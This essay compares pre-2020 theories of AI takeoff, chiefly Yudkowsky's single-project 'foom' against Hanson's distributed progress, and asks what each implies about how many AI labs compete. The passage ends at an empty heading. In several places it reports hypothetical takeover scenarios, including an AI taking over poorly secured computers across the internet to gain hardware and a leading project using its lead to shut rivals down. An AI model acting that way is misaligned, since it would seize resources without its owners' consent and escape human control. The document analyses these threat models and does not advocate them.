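# Whether takeoff theories written before 2020 implied one leading AI project or many comparable labs

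## What a theory of takeoff can say about the AI industry

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Between 2008 and 2019, a handful of writers set out theories of how that period would go. No AI of the time came near human ability across the board, so they argued from evolution, economic history and the way people write software. They disagreed about how fast and how dangerous takeoff would be, and about whether one project would pull away from the rest of the world or progress would be spread over many competitors. Several companies now build AI systems of similar ability, but this doesn't show which side was right, because most of these writers never described the industry they expected, and the best-remembered part of their theories is about a period the industry has not yet reached.

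### The terms

Writers define the start and end of a takeoff differently. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines it as the period from a threshold "often discussed as 'human-level'" to an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. For example, AI might do the work of a competent junior programmer one year and outperform every research institute on earth two years later.

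The usual mechanism of a takeoff is recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* recounts. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine. On a small scale, a program might find a way to train programs 10% faster. Its successor, trained with that method, would then look for another 10% speedup.

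Whether such a loop runs away depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this number k, as physicists do for a nuclear chain reaction. If k is below 1, the process dies out. One improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself, when k is 0.5, and to ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or above, the process continues until something else stops it. On some theories, an AI's improvements to itself begin to compound like this once it reaches a certain level of ability, called the threshold.

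A local takeoff, or "foom", happens inside one project. For example, a company of forty people might have a system that, over one summer, becomes better at research than all other companies and universities combined. Distributed progress resembles the history of the smartphone, in which chip designers, handset makers and app writers each gained from the others' work and none could have grown far alone. Distributed progress can also be very fast, so the disagreement is about how unevenly the growth is spread.

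Lumpiness refers to the size of the steps in AI progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asks whether AI progress will come in large chunks or in a slower and steadier stream. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on such questions, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess that equalled a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem rare in any technology, and the group had verified around five of them. The review's example of a smooth change is a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at once but only replaces a slightly worse player on each.

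Spillover is the spread of one project's advances to others, whether by publication, copying, staff moves, suppliers or sale. Yudkowsky uses it to explain why the leading country doesn't move further and further ahead, even though knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because knowledge crosses borders and China could easily import what others had already worked out. Our hominid ancestors, by contrast, left the chimpanzees further and further behind, because none of their genetic innovations entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

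That leaves the lead, the time the second project needs to reach what the first can do now. This is easy to confuse with a gap in ability. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI futures, made that mistake in 2019 and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). Suppose two identical cars accelerate up a highway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind when it reaches the highway.

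### Many before the threshold, one after it

Discussions of takeoff often conflate three questions: how many projects are close to the front before the threshold, how many cross it at about the same time, and how many can still compete with the leader, bargain with it or restrain it afterwards. Loose vocabulary adds to the confusion. People use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA notes in its textbook, although "fast takeoff" is about speed and "foom" also implies a single winner.

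In a hypothetical example, five labs each improve their AI's ability by one point a week until it reaches a threshold of 100 points, after which it doubles every week. When the first lab reaches the threshold, the second has 96 points, a difference customers would barely notice, and the other three are close behind. The second lab reaches 100 points four weeks later, but by then the first has 1,600. The first lab is still four weeks ahead, but its system is now sixteen times as able as the second lab's, rather than 4% better.

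Once both labs are past the threshold and growing at the same steady rate, the ratio between them is 2 to the power of L/d, where L is the lead and d is the doubling time. If the doubling time is one day instead of one week, a four-week lead gives a ratio of about 270 million. If the leader can use such an advantage to stop the other four labs, the theory implies that there are five labs before the threshold, that one crosses it alone, and that only that lab matters afterwards.

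In a second case, the only difference is that a disgruntled engineer leaks the leader's new system in the first week, and the other four labs are running it by the weekend. All five then go through the takeoff nearly level. A month before the threshold, the industry would have looked the same in both cases, with five labs within four weeks of each other.

A theory could allow for both closely matched projects and a single eventual winner. In the most local scenario that Yudkowsky describes, the nearest competitor may have been "only seven days behind", but the growth that follows widens the lead until the leader can shut its rivals down. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) assumes a gradual takeoff spread over many projects. It still gives a chance of 30% or more that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a technological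 lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus the ones it has kept secret. The project with the most secret discoveries therefore stays ahead, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more.

Kokotajlo came to think that the confusion about leads in this argument overturned its core. Suppose the leading project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes 90% from the public stock. Then most of its acceleration comes from discoveries that speed up its rivals equally, and as general progress speeds up, its lead shrinks when measured in time. The five labs above avoid this only because each one's growth past the threshold comes entirely from inside the lab. So whether many labs before the threshold give way to one leader after it depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress is internal,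 and counting labs before the threshold reveals little about that.

### From assumptions to a market

Even if a theory's author never described an industry, we can infer one by listing what the author assumed about a few things that shape any market and asking what kind of market those assumptions would produce. For AI, the most useful are the number of insights still missing, the cost of computing, the ease of copying and the size of the steps.

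| Assumption | One extreme and the market to expect | The other extreme and the market to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Insights still missing | One or two: any team might find the last one, and nobody can rank the teams beforehand | Hundreds: each team finds a small share and has to buy or copy the rest |
| Cost of computing | A few ordinary machines: a crowd of entrants, some of them tiny | Billions of dollars: a handful of rich firms and governments |
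| Ease of copying | Very hard: an early lead lasts | Easy: followers stay close |
| Size of steps | Large: wide gaps, and sudden changes of leader | Small: narrow gaps that move slowly |

Hanson reasoned this way before the present industry existed. In a November 2008 post, which appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone and listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best product beats the others. Quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial design choices and when earlier wins help a firm win again. It varies less when information leaks and when firms need inputs from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. They drew opposite conclusions about AI from largely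 the same list, which suggests that the list is not slanted towards either of them.

Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, turned similar considerations, several of them Yudkowsky's, into a formal model. A sudden jump in ability favours concentration because some project presumably makes the jump first, and high fixed costs keep competitors out. Ability spreads between projects when code and learned knowledge are easy to trade or when imitation costs less than discovery, though secrecy hinders both. Martin and Eth defined "few" missing breakthroughs as at most two more paradigms and nine more advances, compared with about three major paradigms and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized advances in the history of AI by their count.

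Economists also have a long-standing account of why some firms grow large, which Hanson applied to AI in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its other choices or when a useful contract with a supplier is hard to write, and to buy it otherwise. A writer who thinks an AI's abilities can be cleanly divided into separate services therefore implies many specialised suppliers, rather than the few large ones implied if they can't.

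A hypothetical author might believe that advanced AI requires two missing insights, that it would run on an ordinary computer, and that researchers will keep such insights secret. This author should expect scattered small teams with little revenue, and the eventual winner might look unremarkable a year before winning. Another author, who expects hundreds of small advances, enormous computing bills and constant leaks, should predict a few giant companies within months of each other.

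The second author's market doesn't fit neatly into either "one project" or "many labs". Cost mostly determines how many firms there are, while copying and step size mostly determine how closely matched they are, so a market can have a few closely matched firms, as with large airliners. But on Hanson's list, having fewer competitors tends to widen the gap between the best and the second best. Expensive computing would then reduce the number of firms and also widen the gap between them, unless leaks narrowed it.

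Assumptions about feedback can also affect which companies and countries are in the market. If AI improves chip technology as well as software, Forethought expects power to spread to the owners of the semiconductor supply chain, in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If AI also speeds up the building of chip factories, countries with a strong industrial base gain too.

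Yudkowsky himself pointed out two of the method's limits. First, the assumptions can vary independently, so a theory can combine secretive labs with small steps. Second, one assumption can outweigh all the others. He imagined a simple trick that gives whoever finds it superintelligence five seconds later. A runner-up would be unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds, so there would be one winner whatever the industry looked like the day before. The closer a theory comes to that extreme, the less it implies about the industry before the threshold, and the harder it is to test by observing that industry.

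Some takeoff theories are also too imprecise to predict details such as six firms spaced four months apart. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his view of intelligence was strong enough only for "loose, qualitative conclusions". He might say that things should speed up at some point, but not by how much.

### Reading old theories after the fact

Anyone who now checks old takeoff theories against the AI industry already knows how the industry has turned out so far. This can make an old remark about sharing or secrecy look like foresight, or like an obvious mistake, when the writer meant something else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, searched the two men's debate book for predictions that time had tested. It sensibly asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Even so, it described the search for clear predictions in 700 pages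 as "painful", and readers of the essay disputed its results.

One dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was over whether AIs would be able to pass learned knowledge to each other. The essay sided with Hanson, because nearly everyone now builds on neural networks of much the same design and reuses parts of trained models. A commenter looking at the same industry sided with Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away.

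*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) sets a stricter standard. Forecasters earn credit only if they registered their forecasts in advance, worded them so that people agree whether the event happened, attached probabilities, and made enough forecasts to rule out luck. Theories of takeoff meet few of these conditions. Where probabilities do exist, they can make the evidence look weaker than the rhetoric around it. In 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. If the figures were exactly 1% and 10%, Hanson would have given a 99% chance that this would never happen and Yudkowsky 90%, so its never happening would favour Hanson by a factor of only 1.1.

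It therefore matters whether a statement about the industry is the author's own. A reader can look up a claim introduced with "Hanson wrote", but "Hanson's assumptions imply" introduces a later inference, which may be wrong even where Hanson was right and which he might reject.

The theories date from 2008 to 2019. Yudkowsky's local takeoff and Hanson's distributed progress come from their blog debate in late 2008, as does much of the argument over what happens if brain emulation (a working computer model of a particular scanned human brain) arrives first. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, Paul Christiano's account of slow takeoff in 2018, and Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019.

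## Yudkowsky's local takeoff: one project crosses the threshold

Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* and several other posts from December 2008 that a single AI would probably outgrow the rest of the world, perhaps in less than a week. He defended the idea against Hanson in a live 2011 debate and developed it further in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, collected all of this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

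Yudkowsky had to show that AI progress would at some point become explosive and that this explosive progress would stay within the project where it began. Hanson mainly disputed the second claim.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky begins with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends each payment has received $30 after three years, while one who buys more bonds with each payment earns compound interest. In his notation, reinvestment changes growth from y = mt to dy/dt = my, which is exponential.

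In Yudkowsky's view, human history had never closed this kind of loop at the deepest level. Evolution built the brain, brains produced science, and science produced technology, but technology had not redesigned the brain. Even without that loop, progress had been roughly exponential. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would close the loop, so he expected it to grow faster than any earlier trend suggested.

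In an old slogan, Yudkowsky asked what happens to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power once computers do the research. Suppose the researchers are programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky called the slogan "horrifyingly naive", and he didn't believe that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to explain why he distrusted extrapolation from the years before computers do the research.

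Such a loop can also die out. A programmer can run an optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, on the compiler itself. The compiler might become 50% faster, but only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved itself for a few rounds and then stalled. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

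Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive because dozens of factors speed each other up in a real economy, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can get infinite growth on paper.

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. When k, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced, reached 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance because he understood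 the physics. Someone who kept adding bricks, assuming the neutron count would behave as before, could have killed many students.

Yudkowsky offered several ways for an AI to pass k = 1, and his argument didn't need all of them to be right. One was a sudden gain in hardware, which in the nuclear comparison is like adding more uranium. An AI running on a thousand processors might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might then take over poorly secured computers across the internet, or find a legal way to rent as many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement also runs on all the new hardware and is more likely to lead to another.

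Another was a hidden step in intelligence itself. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. This might mean a few last changes can turn a mediocre mind into a very powerful one, though Yudkowsky called this only "a light suggestion".

The jump Yudkowsky was most willing to predict would come when an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do. It would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, not just its own code. Until then, its deepest improvements would have to come from people. He guessed that an AI would gain this ability at around the level of general human competence and that "the real FOOM" would follow, although a weaker cascade might have started earlier.

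By 2013, Yudkowsky thought the threshold for an intelligence explosion lay far above a better compiler but significantly below a machine version of the mathematician John von Neumann that thought very fast and on many problems at once. An AI could therefore cross the threshold while still bad at many things people do well, such as charming other people.

### Which paths he allowed

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a post of 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky sorted possible futures into those his analysis allowed and those it ruled out. He allowed three:

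- Programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that is duller than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence operates, and explodes.
- Programmers build a mind that does many tasks well but can't do AI theory. They push it upwards themselves, fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability.
- Programmers who understand intelligence deeply build an AI that changes itself only in ways it can show to be safe. He saw this as the only route to an AI that would reliably be good for people.

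He thought the smooth, programmer-driven path less likely, and wrote that it would count as a hit against him "to some degree".

Yudkowsky's analysis ruled out three scenarios. In the first, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then gets stuck. In the second, programmers push an AI past very smart humans to mildly superhuman ability, and it then keeps improving smoothly, with no insight into its own workings and no explosion. The third was what he took to be Hanson's scenario, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting it. In that scenario, a large and diverse population of specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy around them grows together at compound interest.

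On the programmer-driven path, people spend years improving AI in plain view, and it reaches roughly human ability without an intelligence explosion, with the threshold still ahead. Yudkowsky also assumed that such an AI would either already be using huge amounts of the available hardware or would benefit little from more, because otherwise a hundredfold increase might trigger the explosion. So even in 2008, his theory allowed for industry to approach human level gradually and probably at great expense, though he didn't expect this. Smooth progress well beyond the smartest humans would contradict the theory much more directly.

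### A brain in a box in a basement

In the 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. He described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A team much like the small groups then trying to build general AI finds some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and after a while in its basement produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

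Yudkowsky estimated that about ten major insights were missing. He thought one was definitely too few and a thousand too many, and even a hundred seemed unlikely. He admitted this was one of his more intuitive arguments. It came from reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and asking how many more ideas as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality the field needed. Later in the debate, he imagined a secretive group holding five insights while industry published another ten. In that scenario, a small team doesn't have to discover everything itself, because it can use what others publish while keeping its own results secret.

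The number of insights matters because a lead is easier to keep when there are few. As Hanson pointed out in the same debate, a team might have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals probably have thirty that it lacks, so its overall advantage is small. If only one insight matters, one team will probably have it before any other.

Yudkowsky expected the first AI that really worked to be a one-of-a-kind prototype from a research project. It might use published ideas and even published software, but it wouldn't be the product of a mature industry. He expected "one project to go over the threshold", much as our ancestors did while chimpanzees didn't, though he noted that the comparison was inaccurate as evolutionary history.

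One project would then have to outperform everyone else on earth. Yudkowsky thought this was less absurd than it sounds, partly because computer chips are much faster than neurons. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could also experiment on its own thinking and spread onto more machines.

Yudkowsky also thought that people's thinking power adds up poorly in groups. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Together they played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. They could share their thinking only through words and votes, whereas AIs might copy skills directly from one another. Yudkowsky observed that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a company of ten thousand.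 He concluded that a "moderately well-funded project" might be able to buy as much effective thinking power as the whole human race was applying to the problem.

Hanson replied that rival teams have fast computers too, so the speed of silicon wouldn't give the winner an advantage over them. He also doubted that insights could be powerful enough for a tiny project to overtake the world. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its ability by about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough".

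The point about other people's computers is good. Much of what Yudkowsky listed shows how AIs could overtake people, but it favours one AI over the rest only while the other projects have no comparable AI. His argument therefore depends on the intelligence explosion ending before a second project has one.

This is why he cared so much about speed. Hanson had found it hard to believe that an AI could go from weak to world-dominating in a few weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a week is a long time for a computer, enough for a 2 GHz processor to perform about 10^15 sequential operations. An explosion might need fewer than 10^15 such steps or more than 10^19, and he saw no special reason for it to fall in the fairly narrow range between. On that processor, 10^15 steps take about a week and 10^19 take more than a century, and an AI that needed a century would lose to a faster one. He rightly called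 this "a pretty naive version" of the argument, since it assumes that nothing ties the pace of an AI project to things that happen on a human timescale, such as building chip factories or running experiments. He discussed that worry in 2013 and thought that such delays might look short from outside.

The audience had favoured him by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed him by 33 to 32 afterwards.

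### Why an advance would stay where it was made

Even a fast explosion might not produce a single winner if the leading AI's improvements spread to other AIs as it made them. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that they mostly wouldn't spread. A programmer starting a new AI project at the time could get raw data, such as a database of chess games, but couldn't buy what another program had learned from the data and add it to the new one. It was easier to let the new program learn everything from scratch.

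He illustrated the difficulty with two AIs that both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if they started with identical code, their thoughts are now "written in a different language", and someone would have to design a special language before the AIs could exchange thoughts. The problem is much worse for AIs with different designs.

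Improvements to code were hard to share for a similar reason. A change that speeds up one AI is of little use to another with different code. Some general algorithms would be worth selling, but only a few had ever come into wide use. AIs that could understand and adapt each other's improvements could already do AI theory, and by his account the takeoff should have started by then. Trade between diverse AIs would therefore become practical too late to prevent a local explosion.

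Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would need to trade much. Hanson's economy of specialists depends on AIs that can match people in one field and be useless in others. Yudkowsky compared this to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He allowed that chess might be an exception, but he thought an AI that did biology research as well as a human would need a whole mind, which could also learn other jobs.

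Yudkowsky allowed that AIs with the same design and programmers might, with a fair amount of work, exchange what they had learned, and that superintelligent AIs could probably translate between designs. He also said the argument rested on the state of the field in 2008, and challenged Hanson to explain why that would change.

Hanson did so three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that almost every technology begins in a "dizzying variety" of styles and then converges on a standard form. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic tube mail. Once people learn what works, the popular designs attract more users and suppliers, and people who stick with an odd standard tend to be marginalized. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky had judged the field by the visionaries at conferences on general AI, who naturally pursued incompatible ideas, while commercial programmers try much harder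 to match standards and share code. He expected loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that could build on each other's work.

In the 2011 debate he used the example of cars. The first inventors could build whatever they liked, but an established car industry has to fit its products to roads, filling stations and repair shops. Yudkowsky was thinking of the inventors and Hanson of the industry. Each could be right about the stage he had in mind. The dispute would then be about whether AI becomes an industry with common designs before anyone reaches the threshold. If it does, an improvement one lab finds can work in another lab's system with little change.

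Yudkowsky's argument has a further gap. The barriers he described between AIs do little to stop people from spreading ideas. A researcher can read a paper or change employers and then rebuild the same idea in a different system. Keeping a decisive insight inside one project would therefore require secrecy as well as incompatible designs. Yudkowsky seems to have known this. He told the Jane Street audience, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. When Hanson said that secrets leak in every industry, Yudkowsky cited the US National Security Agency as an organisation that keeps them.

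By 2013, Yudkowsky had moved closer to Hanson's view on sharing. Open-source chess programs had "undeniably led to faster progress", because their developers could use each other's improvements. This and Hanson's argument about standards convinced him that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

Yudkowsky didn't find a distributed takeoff reassuring, though. If AIs all over the world shared their improvements, people still couldn't install them in their own brains. Humanity would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. His fear of AI therefore never depended on there being a single winner rather than many labs.

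### Local and distributed explosions

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* contains Yudkowsky's most careful account of what would make a takeoff local. In the local one of the two extremes he described, AI designs are too different for much trade, and a relatively small number of leading projects keep most of their research secret. One project crosses the k = 1 threshold through an unshared basic improvement in its algorithms. Its AI can spread over more and more hardware and still act as a single agent. Late in the process, the AI's abilities increase sharply, for example because it works out how to build molecular machines.

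At the distributed extreme, "many, many" projects have designs similar enough to exchange code and learned knowledge, and each AI gets most of its improvements from outside. Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it, just as Stephen King does better by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. Projects that fall behind catch up easily, and nobody solves 90% of a major problem before someone else has solved 88% of it.

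Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mostly because he expected an AI to get very large returns from improving itself. With large enough returns, the leader wins even if most other conditions favour its rivals. He also relied, "to a lesser degree", on the incompatibility of AI designs. If designs converged as Hanson predicted, Yudkowsky would lose only this secondary argument.

At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said his main argument would fail if intelligence consists of many small pieces that people develop in many different places. Any one project would then do only a tiny fraction of the world's work on AI, so its improvements to itself would add little to its own progress and would not start a chain reaction inside it. He thought the evidence from cognitive science pointed the other way, towards a limited number of major systems working together, but he said this was "not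 a very transferable argument" because it depended on his own grasp of the field.

He also thought people might be able to choose the outcome. If conditions didn't favour a distributed takeoff too strongly, a project with enough money, computing power and talented researchers might get far enough ahead to become the single winner.

### The industry before the threshold

The table separates what Yudkowsky wrote from what it seems to imply about the industry.

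| Feature | What Yudkowsky wrote | What it implies about the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | A small research team builds the first AI that really works; in the local extreme there are relatively few leading projects | Many small groups try, few have a real chance, and outsiders can't tell which |
| Designs | Diverse and mostly incompatible | Each team builds most of its own system, and few firms live by selling parts |
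| Computing | Modest; good ideas and good researchers matter more | The biggest spender has no great advantage |
| Spillover | Published ideas spread, but learned knowledge, code changes and the best insights stay put | Rivals keep up on everything except what turns out to be decisive |
| Threshold | One project crosses it and can then restrain the others | Competition ends soon afterwards |

Yudkowsky didn't say how many serious contenders there would be, so the number of teams is less clear than the basement image suggests. He wrote of a "plethora of visionary prototypes" in the AI of his day, which suggests many projects, but he listed a small number of leading projects among the conditions for an extremely local takeoff. These statements are consistent if most projects never get close to the threshold.

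He was more definite about computing power. In a 2008 comment he suspected that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human's, though he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. In 2011 he said that progress on AI needed bright people with the freedom to work on it, and didn't come from throwing "warm computers at the problem". These passages would not lead a reader to expect a few giant companies with enormous data centres. But he allowed for the programmer-driven path, which could involve huge amounts of hardware, so an industry like that would count more against his expectations than against the theory's core.

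Yudkowsky's argument requires only that the leading project finish its intelligence explosion before the second project starts one and before the leader's crucial advance leaks. It is easy to overestimate the lead this requires. One company need not be visibly ahead for years before the threshold, and in one of his scenarios the rival is only seven days behind.

Yudkowsky may still have expected large gaps between projects. In 2011 he said the history of technology was full of cases in which one team got "way, way, way ahead" of another. Hanson replied that such leads were in narrow technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was a narrow technology too. But his argument doesn't require large gaps, and the basement story is about a team nobody is watching, so a famous front-runner would not fit it well.

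## Hanson's distributed progress: many small advances that leak

At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson compared the basement project in Yudkowsky's scenario to Captain Nemo. In the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, Nemo and a few companions go to an island, where he invents submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons. Hanson thought this made wonderful fiction, but that in real history one place had very rarely got anywhere near that far ahead of the rest of the world. He gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it. He also agreed that growth could become extremely fast, but he didn't expect it to happen in one place. Judging from past jumps in economic growth, he guessed that after the next one the world economy might double in a week to a month.

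In August 2017, Hanson stressed that a local takeoff would require more than very smart machines and fast growth. One small team would also have to beat everyone else, including other teams with similar AIs, at improving its AI or at stealing resources.

### Why small advances favour large groups

Research generally finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson gave the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Its speed and energy efficiency rose unevenly, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total rise. Big ideas also usually need many small ones to make them work.

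Hanson later wrote in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that lumpy changes in narrow technologies add up to smoother change in broader ones. A better bearing might transform one kind of wheel but barely affect transport as a whole. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he expected it to progress at least as smoothly as transport or energy. But progress averages out this way only if advances on different tasks come separately. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into thinking in general, which would improve performance on every task at once.

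Hanson thought the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had already come close to trying Yudkowsky's scenario. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could show a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people at the time understood computers as well as Engelbart, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few missing insights had held it back. He thought even seeing modern software from the future wouldn't have helped the team much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

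Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't made his team much faster at building the next tools, so the loop of improvement was too weak to sustain itself. This answer is fair because the team still did its own thinking, though Engelbart's failure does show that foresight and a head start aren't enough.

An audience member at Jane Street asked Hanson whether many improvements, each making the next one easier, would soon look like just one or two. He answered that it depends on how many people contribute. For example, a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few because more people can help improve it. Hanson accepted that a firm can gain from a specialised tool, but fewer people then work on improving that tool. A project that shares nothing needs a huge advantage to make up for this.

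Shared progress can be fast. If every day someone found a 1% improvement and everyone adopted it, ability would rise about 38-fold in a year without anyone pulling ahead.

Hanson looked for evidence about first movers in three great jumps in growth: the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Humans displaced their closest rivals, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. He estimated that farming spread about equally through farmers moving into new areas and through locals copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world, and northern Europe needed a large economy around it to build things. The first movers' advantage shrank each time, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

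The trend rests on three events, and Hanson called it only a "useful, if weak" guide. Yudkowsky compared AI to the first event, the rise of humans, in which the winner did take nearly everything. He complained that arguments of this kind turn into "reference class tennis", with each side returning to its favourite comparison. Hanson's explanation of the human case suggests choosing between the comparisons by whether rival AI projects can copy each other and trade, as the farmers' neighbours could and the chimpanzees could not.

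### Content against architecture

Hanson thought the dispute depended on how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones, such as facts, routines and strategies. One team might find a design that beats everything else if architecture matters most, but if content matters most, an AI needs a great deal of it, which a large community can accumulate faster than one team can.

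Hanson compared a mind to New York City. The land around it was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, yet nobody deeply understands why the city works so well. A planner could design a city in the desert with better streets and subways, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from its people and the many specific things they do. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

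Yudkowsky's strongest evidence was the chimpanzee. Its brain has almost the same areas as a human brain, but nobody can raise a chimpanzee to be a scientist. Hanson replied that humans had crossed a threshold that let them accumulate culture through language. He also thought chimpanzees could do many simple human jobs if they were willing to take orders, which few animal species are. That might explain why chimpanzees don't do those jobs, but it doesn't explain why they make no discoveries. Hanson had a better reply. Even if some change in the brain set humans apart, the basement scenario requires that more changes of that kind remain to be found. He also argued that a group of people with somewhat better brains, alone in a forest, would still lose to a civilisation with vast accumulated knowledge.

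Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from EURISKO, a self-modifying AI program that stalled. Its creator, Lenat, concluded that it had known too little, so he built Cyc, a huge database of hand-coded common-sense facts. Hanson admired Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and thought that serious AI projects would import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested testing it by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless label, and he expected that the program could then do very little.

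Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, the most advanced AI systems don't need to import anything from it. Hanson had also expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that someone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, have since achieved a lot with raw text and a fairly simple architecture.

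But Hanson also said that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do this on an enormous scale. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists more authors for the work on data (18) than for the architecture. The essay also credits Hanson with saying in 2011 that most successes in AI come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously". A year later AlexNet, an image-recognition network, started the deep learning boom, largely because its developers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger.

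Content matters a great deal, though not in the hand-coded form Hanson admired. Its importance doesn't settle whether progress will be distributed. In 2011 Yudkowsky imagined the AI in the basement downloading civilisation's knowledge from the internet. If the content is public, a single project can copy all of it, and so can each of its rivals. To argue from the importance of content to an economy of many firms, Hanson must also assume that different firms hold different parts of it and that buying or copying a part is cheaper than remaking it.

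### Why secrets leak

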